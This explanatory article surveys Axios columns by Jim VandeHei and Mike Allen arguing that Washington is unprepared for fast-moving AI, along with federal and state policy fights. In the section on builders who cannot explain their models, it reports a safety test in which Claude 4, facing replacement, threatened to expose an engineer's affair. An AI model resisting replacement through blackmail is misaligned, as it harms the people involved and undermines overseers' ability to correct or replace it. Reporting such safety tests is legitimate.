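# Jim VandeHei's argument that Washington is unprepared for fast-moving AI

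## Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and federal AI policy before 2025

Jim VandeHei is an American journalist and the co-founder and chief executive of Axios, a news company in Arlington, Virginia, that publishes short articles and newsletters on politics, business and technology. He and fellow co-founder Mike Allen write "Behind the Curtain", an Axios column that has often covered artificial intelligence since late 2023. They have come to argue that Congress and the White House do not grasp how fast AI is moving or how much is at stake. Their opponents favour a light touch, meaning few or no new legal duties on AI developers, so that developers can build faster. The debate is mainly about the frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that build the most capable models. VandeHei and Allen get much of their material from the people who run those labs.

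### Two careers in Washington news

VandeHei began as a reporter and covered presidents and Congress for over ten years, first at The Wall Street Journal and then at The Washington Post, according to his biography at Hachette Book Group. In 2006 he and a colleague, John Harris, left the Post to start Politico with the media owner Robert Allbritton, and Allen left TIME magazine to join them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) recalled in *Behind the Curtain* that most people did most of their reading early in the morning, while most reporters did not start work until ten, so Politico published its scoops at sunrise. Allen's newsletter, Playbook, began in June 2007 and mixed serious news with birthdays and gossip. BuzzFeed News' *Be Smart* called it "the rubric for how business got done" in Obama's Washington. In 2016 VandeHei and Allen founded Axios with Roy Schwartz.

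Axios targets powerful readers. Its chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, named five groups in The Rebooting Show's *How Axios segments its audience*: influencers, top executives, dealmakers and investors, communicators, and "smart local professionals". Roush (2026) reported that VandeHei added a Saturday newsletter for a select group of chief executives in April 2026.

It is harder to establish how many lawmakers read VandeHei. He and Allen claim that Allen's morning newsletter, Axios AM, reaches about as many leaders in politics, media, technology and business as the Post had daily subscribers when they left, but they give no figure. In a survey of Washington insiders summarised in PR Daily's *By the Numbers*, about 65% read political newsletters daily, down from roughly 75% a year earlier, and Playbook ranked first. Bryan DeAngelis, a former Senate staffer, told the Columbia Journalism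 Review that he read Playbook, Punchbowl and Axios, each for a different purpose. Axios therefore shares this readership with strong rivals. The rank of the people who talk to VandeHei and Allen is better evidence of the column's standing. Jake Sullivan, with three days left as President Biden's national security adviser, telephoned them to warn them about AI.

### What kind of text "Behind the Curtain" is

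In a note under the early instalments, VandeHei and Allen wrote that they based the column on regular conversations, most of them private, with White House and congressional leaders, chief executives and "top technologists".

The November 8, 2023, instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, on fake video, shows how VandeHei and Allen work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and LinkedIn's co-creator, Reid Hoffman, spoke on the record. The most alarming claim came from an unnamed "leading AI architect", who told them that in private tests the developers could no longer tell fake video from real. Readers cannot check what the architect saw or know how many others in the field would have agreed. A former national security official and a senior White House official also spoke anonymously. VandeHei and Allen gave their own verdicts between the quotations and ended with five pieces of advice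 to readers, such as unfollowing people who share nonsense.

All this is in tension with Axios's stated rules. In *Jim VandeHei*, a reply to complaints about Axios's political coverage, VandeHei (2025) explained that the company has no opinion section because readers should not have to separate opinion from serious news under one masthead. He promised to cover subjects including AI "clinically and unemotionally, like a doctor". Yet he and Allen tell governments, companies and readers what to do. They sometimes mark a judgment as theirs with the label "our thought bubble", but often they do not, and readers must then take care to separate what a lab executive told the two writers from what they concluded themselves.

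### Axios's interests in AI

VandeHei's company uses AI heavily and takes money from an AI company. In a March 2026 staff memo, reprinted in Axios (2026), he wrote that Axios was in the top 5% of companies of its size and age outside Silicon Valley for AI use, and that none of this work was in its journalism. In a May 2025 column on white-collar jobs for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he and Allen disclosed that Axios managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before they can get approval for it.

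On January 15, 2025, Axios and OpenAI announced a three-year commercial agreement. Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI would pay for Axios's expansion into Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and that ChatGPT would answer users' questions with attributed summaries, quotations and links from Axios stories. Axios would get access to OpenAI's technology to build its own products. In OpenAI's (2025) announcement, VandeHei credited the company's investment with allowing Axios Local, his chain of city newsletters, to keep expanding.

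Issie Lapowsky gave a fuller account nineteen months later in CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). By then the deal covered thirteen newsletters and allowed OpenAI to train its models on Axios's free, published coverage. Neither company would disclose the sum, or whether Axios had given up the right to sue. Lapowsky also found that most of Axios's coverage of OpenAI does not mention the deal, unless the story is about media deals. VandeHei told her that the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. He said readers could judge for themselves whether the coverage was biased.

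Lapowsky traced VandeHei's conversations with AI companies, including Altman's, about the future of media to late 2023, when the first AI columns appeared. Axios (2025) described "months-long discussions" before the deal, so for at least part of 2024 VandeHei was writing about OpenAI while his company was in talks with it. He and the other founders also kept "substantial stakes" in Axios when Cox Enterprises bought it in 2022 at a valuation of $525 million, according to the Benton Institute's *Cox Enterprises scoops up Axios for $525 million*.

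None of this proves that the money shaped the column. Lapowsky noted that Axios has kept covering damaging allegations about ChatGPT's role in teenage suicides, and a firm that sells AI does not obviously gain from a columnist who calls for more oversight of it. The financial interest is more relevant to the column's premise that AI is powerful and improving quickly, because a chief executive who has staked his company's growth on AI has reasons to believe this apart from what his sources tell him.

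### The columns from 2023 to January 2025

In their first AI columns, VandeHei and Allen argued that nobody could restrain the technology, a bleaker claim than their later one that Washington failed to understand it. They set out their reasoning in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2023) on November 21, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Companies would not hold back, because they were pouring enormous sums into a race. Even if American companies held back, China would not. If every government held back, bad actors could still use open-source models, which anyone can download. Congress was "too divided" to deal with AI regulation in an election year.

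The authors acknowledged that nuclear agreements had slowed proliferation and that an international agreement on fluorocarbons had rescued the ozone layer, but they answered that AI left "no time to build consensus or constituencies". That answer depends entirely on speed, and they offered little evidence of it beyond ChatGPT's 100 million users within weeks. That figure measures how quickly people adopted a product, not how quickly the technology was becoming dangerous. Their diagnosis of a divided Congress also differs from the later one, since a divided Congress can understand a problem well and still pass nothing, and briefings would not fix the division.

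In "AI's doom or boom", a February 2024 instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen collected what AI's builders had said about the technology, but did not try to settle whether it would save or destroy humanity. They reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. They cited similar fears from Geoffrey Hinton, a former AI leader at Google, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and contrasted these with the views of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built faster and without limits. The column does not mention Congress or the White House. VandeHei's later argument rests on its premise about the stakes, to which Axios's own technology editor, Scott Rosenberg, raises a good objection in the column. He pointed out that a belief in AI's immense power puts the people who build it at the centre of the universe, and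 that technologies tend to turn out big but smaller than their sellers promised.

That May, VandeHei and Allen returned to the role of government in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). AI executives had told them of shortages of electricity, chips, data and engineers. VandeHei and Allen responded that a "smart, functioning, forward-looking government" would quickly build chips, data centers and energy sources in America and grant visas to skilled workers. They described Biden's "small but growing AI team" as focused most on domestic chip production, through the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises semiconductor factories. They criticised the government for building too little, and their criticism did not concern regulation.

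The closest statement in 2024 to the later argument came from a source, Altman. In a July interview with Axios (2024), he said he was grateful for some activity at the White House and on Capitol Hill, but added, "I don't think we're seeing the level of seriousness that this warrants." He wanted more data centers and power plants, better security against theft, clear export rules and a U.S.-led global coalition. Much of that would have helped his own company, so his view of Washington may be right but is weak evidence on its own.

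In a warning published on January 18, 2025, Sullivan told VandeHei and Allen that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. He feared the spread of lethal weapons, mass job losses and a flood of misinformation. His main point was that the state would need "a new model of relationship" with private companies, because they were developing AI outside the system of security clearances, whereas governments had controlled atomic weapons and the early space programme. He did not say what the model should be. He had given a similar warning in public five days earlier, at a White House briefing covered in the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

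VandeHei and Allen's account of the Biden administration in that column, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), was mostly descriptive. Whatever Biden's senior officials said in public, every background conversation with them "came back to China". The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but they said bluntly that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. VandeHei and Allen explained the administration's export controls on advanced chips in the same way. They reported Andreessen's complaint that Biden would smother start-ups by keeping AI in the hands of a few large companies, then gave Sullivan's milder account of his own talk with Andreessen. They wrote that Donald Trump, two days from office, seemed "full speed ahead" on AI and would work far more closely with technology executives.

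VandeHei and Allen wrote that they knew nobody in power in AI or governance who did not share Sullivan's broad view of the stakes, and they did not accuse Biden's team of missing them. Four months into Trump's term, in the column on white-collar jobs, they wrote that lawmakers "don't get it or don't believe it" and that the administration and Congress neither regulated AI nor warned the public. Across their columns, they faulted Biden's administration less than Trump's. Their two statements about who understands AI can both be true if the first refers to the senior people they talk to and the second to ordinary members of Congress, but VandeHei and Allen did not make that distinction.

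On January 19, VandeHei and Allen reported that a leading company, "possibly OpenAI", would within weeks announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents", AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps instead of answering one request. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) relied largely on unnamed sources in government and the labs, who said that progress had exceeded projections. They had also learned that Altman would brief officials behind closed doors on January 30. They cautioned that investors have reasons to exaggerate and that models still make things up, and noted that an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, had just complained of "vague AI hype". They did not judge Biden's administration or mention that OpenAI had agreed to fund Axios newsrooms, which had become public four days earlier.

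The column met some scepticism. Meyer (2025) called it "rather breathless" in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that by January 20 Altman himself was trying to calm online rumours of a secret breakthrough.

### What Washington had done by January 2025

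In July 2023, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies accepted voluntary commitments from the White House, including labelling AI-generated media, according to Popular Science's *Why AI could be a big problem for the 2024 presidential election*. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed a long executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Most of it told federal agencies how to adopt and oversee the technology, and Axios (2024) reporters later judged that it largely did not aim to regulate the private sector. The main exception was a requirement that developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

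Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held a series of closed AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023. The forums' stated purpose was to "supercharge" work on bipartisan legislation (quoted in Brookings, 2023). One forum, on elections and democracy, met on November 8, the same day VandeHei and Allen told readers not to expect tough new rules from Congress on fake video. In *Statement of Jessica Brandt*, Brandt (2023) warned the senators that day about the speed of change, saying that "risks that once seemed remote now appear immediate".

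The forums led to a non-binding roadmap in May 2024, in which the four senators called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI research and left the drafting of laws to the standing committees. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, published a report, also non-binding, with 89 recommendations and advised Congress to proceed incrementally.

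Biden's officials moved further on China, much as they had told VandeHei and Allen in private. They held the first U.S.-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Associated Press, *U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China and others*, 2024). Sullivan recounted in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December the administration was preparing new limits on exports of AI chips, Axios (2024) reported.

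Congress had passed narrower measures, including AI provisions in the annual defence law (Mintz, 2025), but no broad statute setting out what AI developers must do. After the November election, the law firm Mintz (2024) thought that Democrats might try to pass some AI legislation in the last weeks of the session and that Republicans might oppose it, but no broad law followed.

That gap left room for the states, which is why federal preemption became so contested. Under preemption, federal law overrides state law on the same subject, either because Congress writes this into a statute or because a court finds that the two conflict. A president has much less power to override state law alone, and legal experts told Axios (2025) that Trump's later order against state AI laws rested on a weak reading of the Constitution. Congress could also pass a moratorium, which would bar states from enforcing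 their own AI laws for a fixed period, without first writing federal rules to replace them.

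## What VandeHei and Allen say Washington is missing, and what they want done

From May 2025, VandeHei and Allen often wrote about what the federal government was failing to do about AI. They argue that AI improves faster than institutions react. The people who build it warn of serious harm and admit that they do not fully understand their own models. In VandeHei and Allen's account, the government says little because it fears losing to China or alarming workers. The public therefore learns late, and politicians make policy in a panic.

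### A forecast about jobs

VandeHei and Allen put most of this into one column, "A white-collar bloodbath", on May 28, 2025. Dario Amodei told them that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10-20% within one to five years. The column gives no calculation for either number. Amodei thought it quite possible that a fifth of people would be out of work while the economy grew 10% a year. VandeHei and Allen wrote that other AI executives had privately expressed the same concern to them.

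In the column's account, labs first improve their models until they match people at more and more tasks. Companies initially use the models mostly to help employees, as Anthropic's research found they were doing in 2025. Then executives see how much they could save with agents that do the whole job. They stop opening new positions, stop replacing people who leave, and hand existing work to machines. VandeHei and Allen expected companies to make this switch "almost overnight". They conceded that past technologies had destroyed many jobs but created more over the long run, so their case for a government warning depends more on the pace of the change than on the final number of jobs.

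Their next evidence came from employers. In Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight*, published that September, VandeHei wrote that he and Allen had just spoken privately with 20 chief executives, all of whom were scaling back their hiring plans. He also quoted Ford's Jim Farley, who expected AI to replace half of the country's white-collar workers, and Amazon's Andy Jassy, who expected a smaller corporate workforce within a few years. These executives are better witnesses than Amodei on one point, since they decide whom to hire and do not sell frontier models as their main business. But they were describing plans, and reduced hiring at 20 firms falls far short of 10% unemployment. An executive who wants to cut staff for other reasons may also find AI a convenient explanation.

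### How far ahead the labs are

VandeHei and Allen make their fullest case about speed in "We've been warned", an April 2026 column that lists six facts from the previous 60 days. Some concern money. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion, and public software companies had lost $2 trillion in value in ten weeks as investors guessed which of their products AI would replace. These figures measure how fast customers and investors moved, which is only loosely connected to how fast the models improved.

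Anthropic had decided not to release a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, because the model could find critical security flaws in the operating systems and browsers that most people use. Instead, it gave access to a little over 40 organisations so that they could repair their defences first. No regulator had required this, and VandeHei and Allen pointed out that another company might choose differently. The head of Anthropic's coding product, Boris Cherny, also said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. VandeHei and Allen took this as the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human work. Writing code is only part of that research, but OpenAI's chief scientist was aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028.

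The government sees little of this as it happens. In June 2025, VandeHei and Allen wrote that the labs voluntarily told a few people in government what their models could do, but did not tell Congress or any outside body with power over them. In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen explained that lab employees work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on later ones months ahead. A lawmaker who studies the latest public model is therefore already behind. This is the columns' best argument that institutions lag, because it holds regardless of one's views on jobs or extinction.

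### Builders who cannot explain their models

"The scariest AI reality", from June 2025, is about how little the labs understand their own models. VandeHei and Allen contrasted large language models with Microsoft Word, which follows instructions that people wrote. A large language model learns from much of the internet and picks each next word using so many variables that its engineers cannot say exactly why it gave a particular answer, even though they know what data went in. As an example, they cited a safety test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model fictional emails suggesting that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him, and Anthropic could not fully explain why.

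VandeHei and Allen also had ChatGPT describe its own opacity and asked someone at OpenAI to confirm the answer. Amodei is a much better source. He had written that spring that this lack of understanding was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". None of the companies disputed this, but they replied that people can tame and trust a technology without fully understanding it. They have a point, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But an AI model, unlike aspirin, can act differently when it reads that someone plans to stop using it.

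By September 4, 2026, VandeHei and Allen had gone further, writing in a column in Allen's newsletter *AI's black box* (2026) that AI's makers "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". They quoted Altman, who had just written that no one fully understands the consequences of AI. But his remark is about AI's effects on the world, and someone could agree with it and still think the models are quite controllable.

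VandeHei and Allen first argued for taking the builders' fears seriously by borrowing a question from Amodei, "What if they're right?" They counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. They repeated Amodei's estimate of a 10-25% chance that AI destroys humanity, put Elon Musk's as high as 20%, and asked whether readers would board a plane at those odds. The argument needs only a modest chance of disaster, so it can persuade even a reader who thinks the builders are probably wrong. But the plane comparison makes the percentages seem more precise than they are, because they are personal guesses and not rates calculated from records of flights and crashes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who also called the risk "pretty high", expected people to rally as the danger grew. They would have to notice the danger in time, which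 VandeHei and Allen doubt they will.

In July 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported that almost every AI leader they asked in private named the same worst fear, a pathogen that someone designs with AI's help and that spreads too quickly to stop. They called this plausible but not likely. They also cited a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The study defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. An event could cause that much damage with far fewer deaths, so the 12% is not an estimate of the chance of the plague the column describes.

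By November 2026, VandeHei and Allen were no longer posing this as a question. "Just believe them," they wrote in "When reality shouts". They offered two new kinds of evidence, both weaker than they look. One was a run of "near-daily glitches at airports or banks". Two days earlier, VandeHei and Allen (2026) had written in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* that most of these failures seemed to come from companies and agencies trying to protect their systems against future attacks. Failures with that cause are an effect of AI, but not a sign that anyone has lost control of it.

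The other was a claim, which they called "our reporting", that two dozen researchers inside the labs thought their AI was too powerful and uncontrollable to release. It seems to come from a story by another Axios journalist, Madison Mills, which ran the same day in Allen's newsletter *AI employees sound alarm* (2026). Mills had talked to more than two dozen sources about unease at the labs and found that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. These findings are serious, but VandeHei and Allen overstated them.

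### Two explanations for Washington's silence

VandeHei and Allen sometimes blame the government's silence on ignorance and sometimes on a deliberate choice to race China, and they seldom separate the two. In "A white-collar bloodbath", they complained that lawmakers "don't get it or don't believe it" and called most members of Congress "woefully uninformed". But they also wrote that the government said little because it was worried about losing ground to China or "spooking workers". If it was worried about frightening workers, it presumably understood that they had reason to be afraid.

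Most of the evidence that Washington is ignorant about AI concerns Congress. VandeHei and Allen remarked in June 2025 that the House, "despite knowing so little about AI", had voted to stop states regulating it for ten years. That October, Senator Bernie Sanders told Axios that Congress had not even begun to discuss AI's implications. VandeHei and Allen also wrote in *An AI Marshall Plan* (2025) that Trump rarely mentioned AI in private or spoke of it in any detail.

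The evidence for a deliberate choice comes mostly from the executive branch. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI, Vance said he didn't know. "If we take a pause, does [China] not take a pause?" he asked, in a remark VandeHei and Allen quoted. He feared that America would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. VandeHei wrote in Axios that September that other top officials called the race with China existential, argued that new technologies create more and better jobs in time, and dismissed warnings of mass job losses as doomerism. These officials had heard Amodei's case and disagreed with it, rather than failing to understand it.

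Another motive is electoral caution. VandeHei and Allen (2025) wrote in *Ever-growing AI inequality gap* that most politicians did not want to tell voters that AI might take their jobs, "even if they think it's true".

The difference matters because a briefing can inform a member of Congress who knows little about AI, but it will not persuade an official who has weighed the warnings and still gives priority to beating China, or embolden one who fears voters. Events in September 2026 suggest that a lack of information was not the main problem. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". VandeHei and Allen counted 142 million views of the warning on X. By the next afternoon, members of both parties were calling for action. Ted Cruz, one of the Senate's loudest advocates of beating China, called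 the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Amodei and others had been giving VandeHei and Allen similar warnings for years, so the main thing lawmakers learned that week was how many voters were watching.

On cybersecurity, VandeHei and Allen complain more about Washington's lack of capacity. In November 2026, more than 50 leaders in government, business and AI told them that cyberattacks would be constant and highly disruptive over the next 18 months. These leaders ranged from people who want no restraints on AI to people who want it stopped, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among lab executives. Some of them have a commercial interest, such as the head of Booz Allen, a large government contractor in cybersecurity. But the hedge fund Bridgewater said it was managing its own money on the assumption that there was a one-in-three chance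 of an economically destabilising attack within a year.

VandeHei and Allen wrote that the government was understaffed and had little AI expertise. Until that month, they wrote, the White House and Congress had focused more on safety rules and data centers than on imminent cyber risks. But they also wrote that even a government full of experts could not reliably secure so many old systems. If that is right, better-informed officials would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

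### What the public knows, and when

In May 2025 VandeHei and Allen wrote that most Americans paid little attention to AI and would realise what was happening only when it was too late. In their October column they also argued that AI investment was holding up the stock market and the economy, while people who owned few shares faced higher energy prices and found entry-level jobs harder to get. Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, on the right both believed that this division between winners and losers could cause a working-class revolt.

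Public unawareness later became a less plausible explanation. The following February, *AI's biggest threats* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collected polls showing that Americans were worried about AI. In one, 63% said that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and in another, 77% were concerned that it could threaten humanity. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told VandeHei and Allen that government had not done a good job of helping people separate fact from fiction. Their complaint was now that Americans had noticed AI and disliked it, but no one in authority had given the public a reliable account of it.

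VandeHei and Allen offered a reason for this in September. A mid-career manager who uses AI to search the web and polish emails finds it modestly useful and doesn't understand why others make so much of it, while an Anthropic data scientist spends all day with rapidly improving models and talks at night about whether they will cure cancer or kill everyone. If the labs tell the manager that today's AI will change his life, his own experience makes him doubt it, and if they tell him that future AI could be catastrophic, he asks why they are building it.

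VandeHei and Allen fear what will happen when people like this manager learn the truth from a disaster. In "When reality shouts", they imagined an attack on the electricity grid, or a pathogen released at an elementary school. "We'll panic and make rushed, emotional decisions and bad policies," they wrote. They gave no example of such a policy, but the fear is reasonable. It can appeal to someone who dislikes regulation, since laws Congress writes in the week after an attack are likely to be cruder than laws it has debated for a year.

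### From briefings to a power to shut models down

At first VandeHei and Allen asked for little. In May 2025, drawing on talks with Anthropic and others, they proposed public warnings, help for workers in using AI, and either a joint congressional committee on AI or more formal briefings for all lawmakers. The largest idea was Amodei's. He told them that each time someone paid to use a model, the government might take perhaps 3% of the revenue and redistribute it. He called this a "token tax", after the small units of text that models process, and noted that it was against his own interest.

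A month later VandeHei and Allen published a fuller programme, named after the Marshall Plan. They wrote that of its steps, "None requires regulation or dramatic shifts." They wanted Trump to stop alienating Canada and Europe and to form an alliance of countries that would follow American AI rules, supply materials such as rare earths, and oppose China. At home they wanted the federal government to work with states and schools on job training, and chief executives to pay for retraining and look for new lines of business that would create jobs.

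One proposal, which VandeHei and Allen attributed to several lawmakers and AI experts, was a committee drawn from both parties and both chambers of Congress. Under top-secret clearance, it would examine models before release. It would also prepare the public for effects on particular jobs, teach other members of Congress about AI, and watch for models that might escape human control. VandeHei and Allen called it a "congressional kill switch", but they described no power to switch anything off. It is also unclear how the committee would get access to the models. They compared it to the committee that oversaw nuclear weapons from the 1940s to the 1970s, but the government owned those weapons, while private companies own frontier models. Congress would have to rely on the companies' goodwill or compel them by law, which would be regulation.

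The plan was mild partly because VandeHei and Allen saw no willingness in Washington to do anything stronger. By October they had mostly stopped making proposals and thought AI would probably keep growing more powerful "with little national preparation for the consequences".

In July 2026 VandeHei took his argument to a larger audience in a Wall Street Journal essay. He called for a working group "with actual authority", drawn from government, the labs, business, labour, economics, public health and ethics, whose members would be "paid to anticipate, not to react haphazardly". He still described the national challenge as "winning the AI race". He quoted these passages two months later in "It's not too late", where he gave the group four jobs: to map problems and benefits before they arrive, write policies before anyone needs them, be honest with the public, and spread the gains.

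VandeHei's real break with 2025 came in that September column, which he wrote without Allen. He now wanted a governing body with the expertise to understand frontier models and the power to shut them down if they behaved dangerously. He also asked for a special session of Congress and for select committees, which Congress sets up for one subject outside its standing committees. He would let companies build data centers if they supplied a community's energy, made up for water use and environmental damage, and shared the profits with residents. He called it "nonsense" to think that a country cannot advance AI quickly and regulate it wisely at the same time, a premise that had shaped the earlier plan.

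VandeHei told readers to think of the list "as me channeling their private views", referring to lawmakers, White House officials and AI labs, so it is hard to know which proposals are his own and which sources backed each item. He wrote that most major labs wanted a governing body and would accept it if it bound their rivals too. This is believable, because a lab that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but an unnamed executive also risks nothing by saying so in private. VandeHei did not explain who would appoint the body, what would count as dangerous behaviour, or how it could decide as fast as the technology moves.

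His position on China also changed. The 2025 plan would have united most of America's friends against China. Now he wanted the two countries to negotiate a framework modelled on nuclear arms control, and to begin while America was ahead and had the most leverage. To readers who thought Beijing would never agree, he replied that an authoritarian government has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody can control. The two positions are compatible, since a country can build alliances and still negotiate with its rival. But the new one depends on Chinese leaders sharing the labs' fears, and VandeHei did not say how either side would check that the other was complying.

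By late November VandeHei and Allen wanted Congress to make AI its only short-term priority. They wrote that most leading labs would gladly slow down a bit and accept "government oversight with teeth" if their rivals did, and would help agencies and businesses secure their software. But either Trump's AI team or congressional leaders would have to force them. They acknowledged that Trump was reluctant to slow anything down, but said his top cyber officials privately agreed with them.

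### Why they keep asking for a public debate

Explaining AI to the public is the only remedy that VandeHei and Allen never dropped. In May 2025 they wanted briefings for every lawmaker, not only a few specialists, because better-informed officials could better inform the public. The committee they proposed that June would have reported on threatened jobs ahead of time. In November 2026 "Level with the American public" was one of only three steps on their list, and they asked for leaders who would discuss "the good, bad and ugly of AI" nearly every day.

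This demand fits their diagnosis better than the briefings do. If politicians keep quiet because they fear voters, they have less reason to do so once voters already know the risks. Workers can also use a warning to choose a different career, even if Congress does nothing.

Yet their own reporting gives reason to doubt that such a debate would go well. In February 2026 VandeHei and Allen observed that each new model, and each boast about it, probably made voters more anxious. In September VandeHei was counting on that anxiety, and wrote that "toxic AI politics could force mind-changing that was unthinkable two months ago". Angry voters a few weeks before an election are likely to produce the rushed, emotional policy that he and Allen warned against in November, though he may be right that nothing else will move Trump and Congress.

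## The light-touch case and the fight over state AI laws

The officials whom VandeHei and Allen criticise have reasons for leaving AI developers largely alone, some of them good. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have also tried repeatedly to override state AI laws, but by December 2026 no federal statute did so. VandeHei and Allen wrote little about this fight. Their colleagues, including Ashley Gold, Maria Curi and Stef Kight, did most of Axios's reporting on it.

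### Why leave developers alone?

Trump's main reason for opposing state AI laws is competition with China. "There's only going to be one winner here," he said in December 2025, and he thought it would be either America or China (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*). He argued that companies wanted to build in the United States but could not if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar case in June 2025, quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Johnson Says Hotly Contested Provision Will Stay Tucked Away In Big, Beautiful*. He feared that "deep blue states" would stifle AI with regulation and that national security would suffer.

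The argument is stronger than the slogan about fifty approvals, because a frontier lab sells much the same model everywhere. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live, as global companies did with Europe's privacy law. If so, California legislators can in effect write rules for Texans, who cannot vote them out. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) proposed that Congress govern the national AI market and states police harmful uses within their borders. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

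Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opposes Trump's methods. But he concedes in the CSIS paper *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* that state privacy laws already differ so much that complying with them is a real burden, especially for small businesses and start-ups. He found little evidence, as of December 2025, that state AI laws had slowed development. The main state laws on frontier models require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to get "approvals" before releasing a model.

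Johnson has also argued that Congress should not write rules for a technology it does not yet understand. In an interview for Axios' *Johnson's hands-off plans for AI* (2024), he said he wanted Congress to stay out of the way and was very wary of "red tape". His talks with people such as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had informed this view. VandeHei and Allen agree with Johnson that most of Congress knows little about AI, but they want members to learn quickly, whereas he thought their lack of knowledge was a reason to wait.

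David Sacks, a technology investor who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar, argues that a lab that fears the pace of AI can slow itself down, and that its warnings may serve to lock in rules that suit it. Some evidence supports his suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier models before it passed, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. Yet the state bills often apply only above a high threshold of computing power, cost or revenue, so they are unlikely to help large labs burden smaller rivals, which would be exempt.

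Sacks's other point is harder to defend because a lab has a lot to lose if it slows down alone. Anthropic did restrict the release of Mythos without being legally required to, but a lab loses less by holding back one product than by slowing all its research while rivals carry on.

Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, responded to the forecasts of mass unemployment at an Axios summit in September 2025. VandeHei had opened the event by interviewing Amodei, who suspected that the government would have to provide for people during a transition. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reports that Helberg, who closed the event, rejected the idea that government must "hold the hands of every single person getting displaced" and said planners underestimated the "incredible adaptability and resourcefulness of the private sector".

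VandeHei later moved some way towards Helberg's view. In a June 2026 Axios article about his year of experimenting with AI, he wrote that "short-term job losses are overhyped". He had expected AI to shrink Axios's staff, and it had cut some costs, but he now thought the company would hire more people than he would have guessed a year earlier because AI had made new lines of business possible. Axios is only one company, but this is the kind of adaptation Helberg had in mind, and VandeHei had helped publicise Amodei's forecast. Helberg's argument does not extend to cyberattacks or engineered pathogens, against which a resourceful workforce is little protection.

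### Trump's policy in 2025

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) later described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is an exaggeration, because Biden's order had asked little of developers.

The administration set out its wider strategy in America's AI Action Plan that July. As CSIS recounted, the plan opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules before awarding discretionary AI funding, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to examine whether state rules interfered with its work.

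The plan also called for research on how to interpret and control AI models, for better ways of evaluating them, and for government testing of the strongest ones for national security risks. A month earlier, VandeHei and Allen had described Washington as "doing nothing to slow or police" the labs. The plan did neither, but its call for research plainly reflected the warning that developers do not understand their own models. CSIS found few concrete details of how the administration would carry out these proposals.

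### Congress says no twice

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. VandeHei and Allen said the House had voted for it "despite knowing so little about AI". They added that neither Congress nor the AI companies understood how powerful AI would be in a year, "much less a decade from now".

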